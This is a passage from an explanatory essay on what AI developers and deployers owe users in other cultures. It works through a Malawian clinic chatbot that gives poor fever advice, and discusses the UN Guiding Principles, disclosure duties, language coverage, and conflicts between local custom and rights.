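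The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are more definite, though they aren't legally binding. They distinguish between a company that causes a harm, one that contributes to it, and one whose products or services are linked to it through a business partner. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help to remedy it, while one that is only linked to the harm should use its influence over the partner. If the developer knew that its model assumed that patients were in rich countries and didn't disclose this, it arguably contributed to the boy's illness. If it had clearly warned the firm and the firm had ignored the warning, the developer could more plausibly argue that it was only linked to the illness and so didn't have to help remedy it.

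Under the Principles, companies should also look for harms in advance, and the Principles apply even where a government doesn't enforce its own laws. But they cover human rights, such as the right to health, so they would hardly apply to a model suggesting a beef roast to someone in Chennai. They also set a standard of avoiding harm, which is much less demanding than equal quality everywhere.

### Deployers know the setting better

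The firm in Lilongwe knows about malaria, but the developer may not have thought about Malawi at all. Raman and colleagues account for this difference in knowledge when they propose how to divide duties between providers, who make a model available to others, and deployers. They write about fairness between social groups, which overlaps with cultural robustness. They would regulate how companies gather information rather than require particular results.

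| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study how training choices affect fairness in finished products, or release enough information for outsiders to do so | |
| Disclosure | Which deployers use the model, and in which fields | Which groups use the product, how it personalises answers, and what people use it for |
| Evaluation | Report general links between the model's behaviour and social groups | Test before and after launch, with real and artificial data, using insiders and outsiders |

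Under this proposal, the developer would disclose that a firm in Malawi uses its model for health advice. If several clinics then reported bad advice about fevers, an auditor could see that they all used the same model. The firm would record which languages its users write in and test the chatbot on realistic questions. Raman and colleagues warn that collecting such information can endanger some people, such as non-citizens, so a refugee's nationality shouldn't end up in a file that the police can read. They also warn that user reports miss harms that users don't recognise. The mother might never learn that the advice was wrong, so the firm would also need to review a sample of conversations.

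Providers' duties in this scheme are mostly indirect because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's biases carry over into the products deployers build on it, and because removing a bias can make a model less useful. For example, a model that can't handle racist language may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

Neither reason is strong in the fever case. The firm didn't retrain the model, so the chatbot kept the model's default, and no clinic needs a model whose answers leave out malaria. Raman and colleagues say they don't mean to absolve providers, and they expect that better technical understanding may eventually justify giving more responsibility to companies earlier in the chain. There is already a fairly good case for doing so with default assumptions about where a user lives.

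The proposal may also leave a gap. Raman and colleagues want requirements to reflect how severe, widespread and avoidable a harm is, who bears it, and what the responsible company can afford. A firm of six people can't afford much, so if its duties are reduced to match and the developer's stay indirect, nobody may test the advice given for feverish children. A developer could fill the gap quite cheaply by giving small deployers a set of health questions to adapt.

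A developer who knows the setting can still rely on a poor test. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who knows India but uses someone else's evaluation for an educational tool. When he takes the tool to Indian villages, he finds that the evaluation rewarded individual achievement, whereas pupils there value working together.

### Seven thousand languages

No company can serve all of the world's 7,000 or so languages well. This is a strong objection to a duty of equal quality, since nobody can be obliged to do what they can't, but a weak objection to a duty of disclosure. If a developer put 100 health questions to its model in each of 7,000 languages, and two people each spent five minutes grading every answer, the grading would take about 117,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 65 people. A frontier developer could pay for this. Finding the graders would be much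 harder, because many languages have few speakers with medical training and some have no written form. But the developer could still publish a list of the languages it hasn't tested, which would cost almost nothing.

The minimum safety standard falls somewhere in between. A developer can meet it in an untested language by having the model refuse risky questions, but refusing can also do harm, since someone who lives six hours from a clinic might be better off with mediocre advice than with none. A sensible standard would therefore consider what people would do without the chatbot. In an emergency, the model could at least tell them to seek help quickly.

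A related objection is that governments and communities should build their own models. They may have good reasons to, but there is little evidence that national models work better, and Malawi has far less money for this than India or Singapore. As long as the clinic uses the American model, the possibility of a Malawian one doesn't help the boy. A good local model would make a difference, because the developer could then withdraw from the market without leaving patients worse off.

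### Who may define a culture

If the developer accepts its duty and tries to make the model suit Malawians, it faces the legitimacy problem, because someone has to decide what suits them and nobody in Malawi elected the company to do it. The problem doesn't arise with malaria, which is a matter of fact, but it does when an unmarried teenager asks the chatbot about contraception, because Malawians disagree about how frankly a clinic should answer.

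The developer can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because the model will answer somehow, and its default also favours some people's values. One option is to ask the public. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries for Google. When respondents picked the three aspects of identity that mattered most to their culture, 48% chose religion or tradition, more than chose any other aspect. Other answers varied widely between countries. Ethnicity or tribe was chosen by 70% of Nigerians but only 12% of Italians, so a developer that treated nationality as culture would misjudge many Nigerians. The researchers also asked whether there were parts of people's culture that AI should never represent, which they call "redlines".

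Such a survey is better than guessing, but it gives a company only a limited mandate. The questionnaires in India and Nigeria were in English, which left out many of the people whom language gaps affect most. Only 56 people in Cameroon took part. Google also chose the questions and can decide what to do with the answers. Even if most members of a religion want a subject kept out of AI, a minority of them may badly want to discuss it.

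Mohamed, Png and Isaac would go beyond consultation to "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of the industry learn from those at its margins instead of instructing them. In the clinic's case, Malawian nurses and patients could decide how the chatbot discusses contraception, and the developer would make the model follow their decision. Some theorists object to framing the matter as a question of duties at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Inés Valdez would replace talk of obligations with talk of power, coalitions and contestation. On that view, what a developer owes Malawians matters less than whether Malawians can make it respond to them. This is a useful correction, but people who want to pressure a company still need to say what it should do.

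The legitimacy problem affects the four duties unequally. A developer needs no mandate to publish its test results and almost none to prevent deaths from malaria. It needs the strongest mandate to provide equal quality, because someone has to define a good answer for every culture before anyone can compare quality across cultures.

### When custom conflicts with rights

Respecting local norms can also mean going along with injustice. Suppose a woman asks the clinic's chatbot whether she can book an operation before her husband gets home. If custom in her village says that he should decide, a model that only follows local norms would tell her to wait. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate and, where local requirements conflict with those rights, look for ways to honour them as far as they can. The chatbot should therefore not tell her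 that she needs her husband's permission if the law doesn't require it.

Even so, the chatbot should not necessarily tell her to go ahead, because she might face violence at home if she books the operation. Iranmanesh and colleagues base their test on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between the rights people have on paper and what they are able to do. In the HearsayBench results, social safety was the lowest of the six scores for 11 of the 15 models. A good answer would tell her what her rights are, ask whether acting on them would put her in danger, and mention a nurse she could talk to privately. Cultural knowledge helps protect her rights here, because a model with no information about her village can't identify the danger.

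Some cases are harder to resolve. For example, a government might order a developer to stop its chatbot from giving any advice on contraception. The developer could comply without telling users, comply and tell them that the chatbot leaves out some advice, or refuse and risk a ban. Leaving the country might allow the developer to keep to its principles, but it might also deprive patients of everything else the chatbot does well.

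### Graver risks

Some people think that developers should spend their effort on worse dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control or help to make weapons. An engineer who had to choose between preventing a catastrophe and improving the chatbot's knowledge of Malawian breakfasts should prevent the catastrophe. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right.

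But that rule also ranks treating a child's malaria well above most of what developers work on, such as making better slide decks. The Principles add that a company can't make up for violating rights in one place by doing good elsewhere, so preventing a pandemic wouldn't excuse a developer that hid a dangerous fault from clinics. The two kinds of work also overlap. A developer that wants its model to refuse to help with weapons in every language needs native speakers and reliable judges in many of them, and the same people could check some health advice.

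The objection is strongest against requiring equal quality everywhere, which could take up almost any amount of staff time. It has some force against requiring developers to repair minor failures. It has very little against requiring disclosure, because a developer with no engineers to spare can still tell the firm in Lilongwe that it has never tested its model's medical advice in Chichewa.
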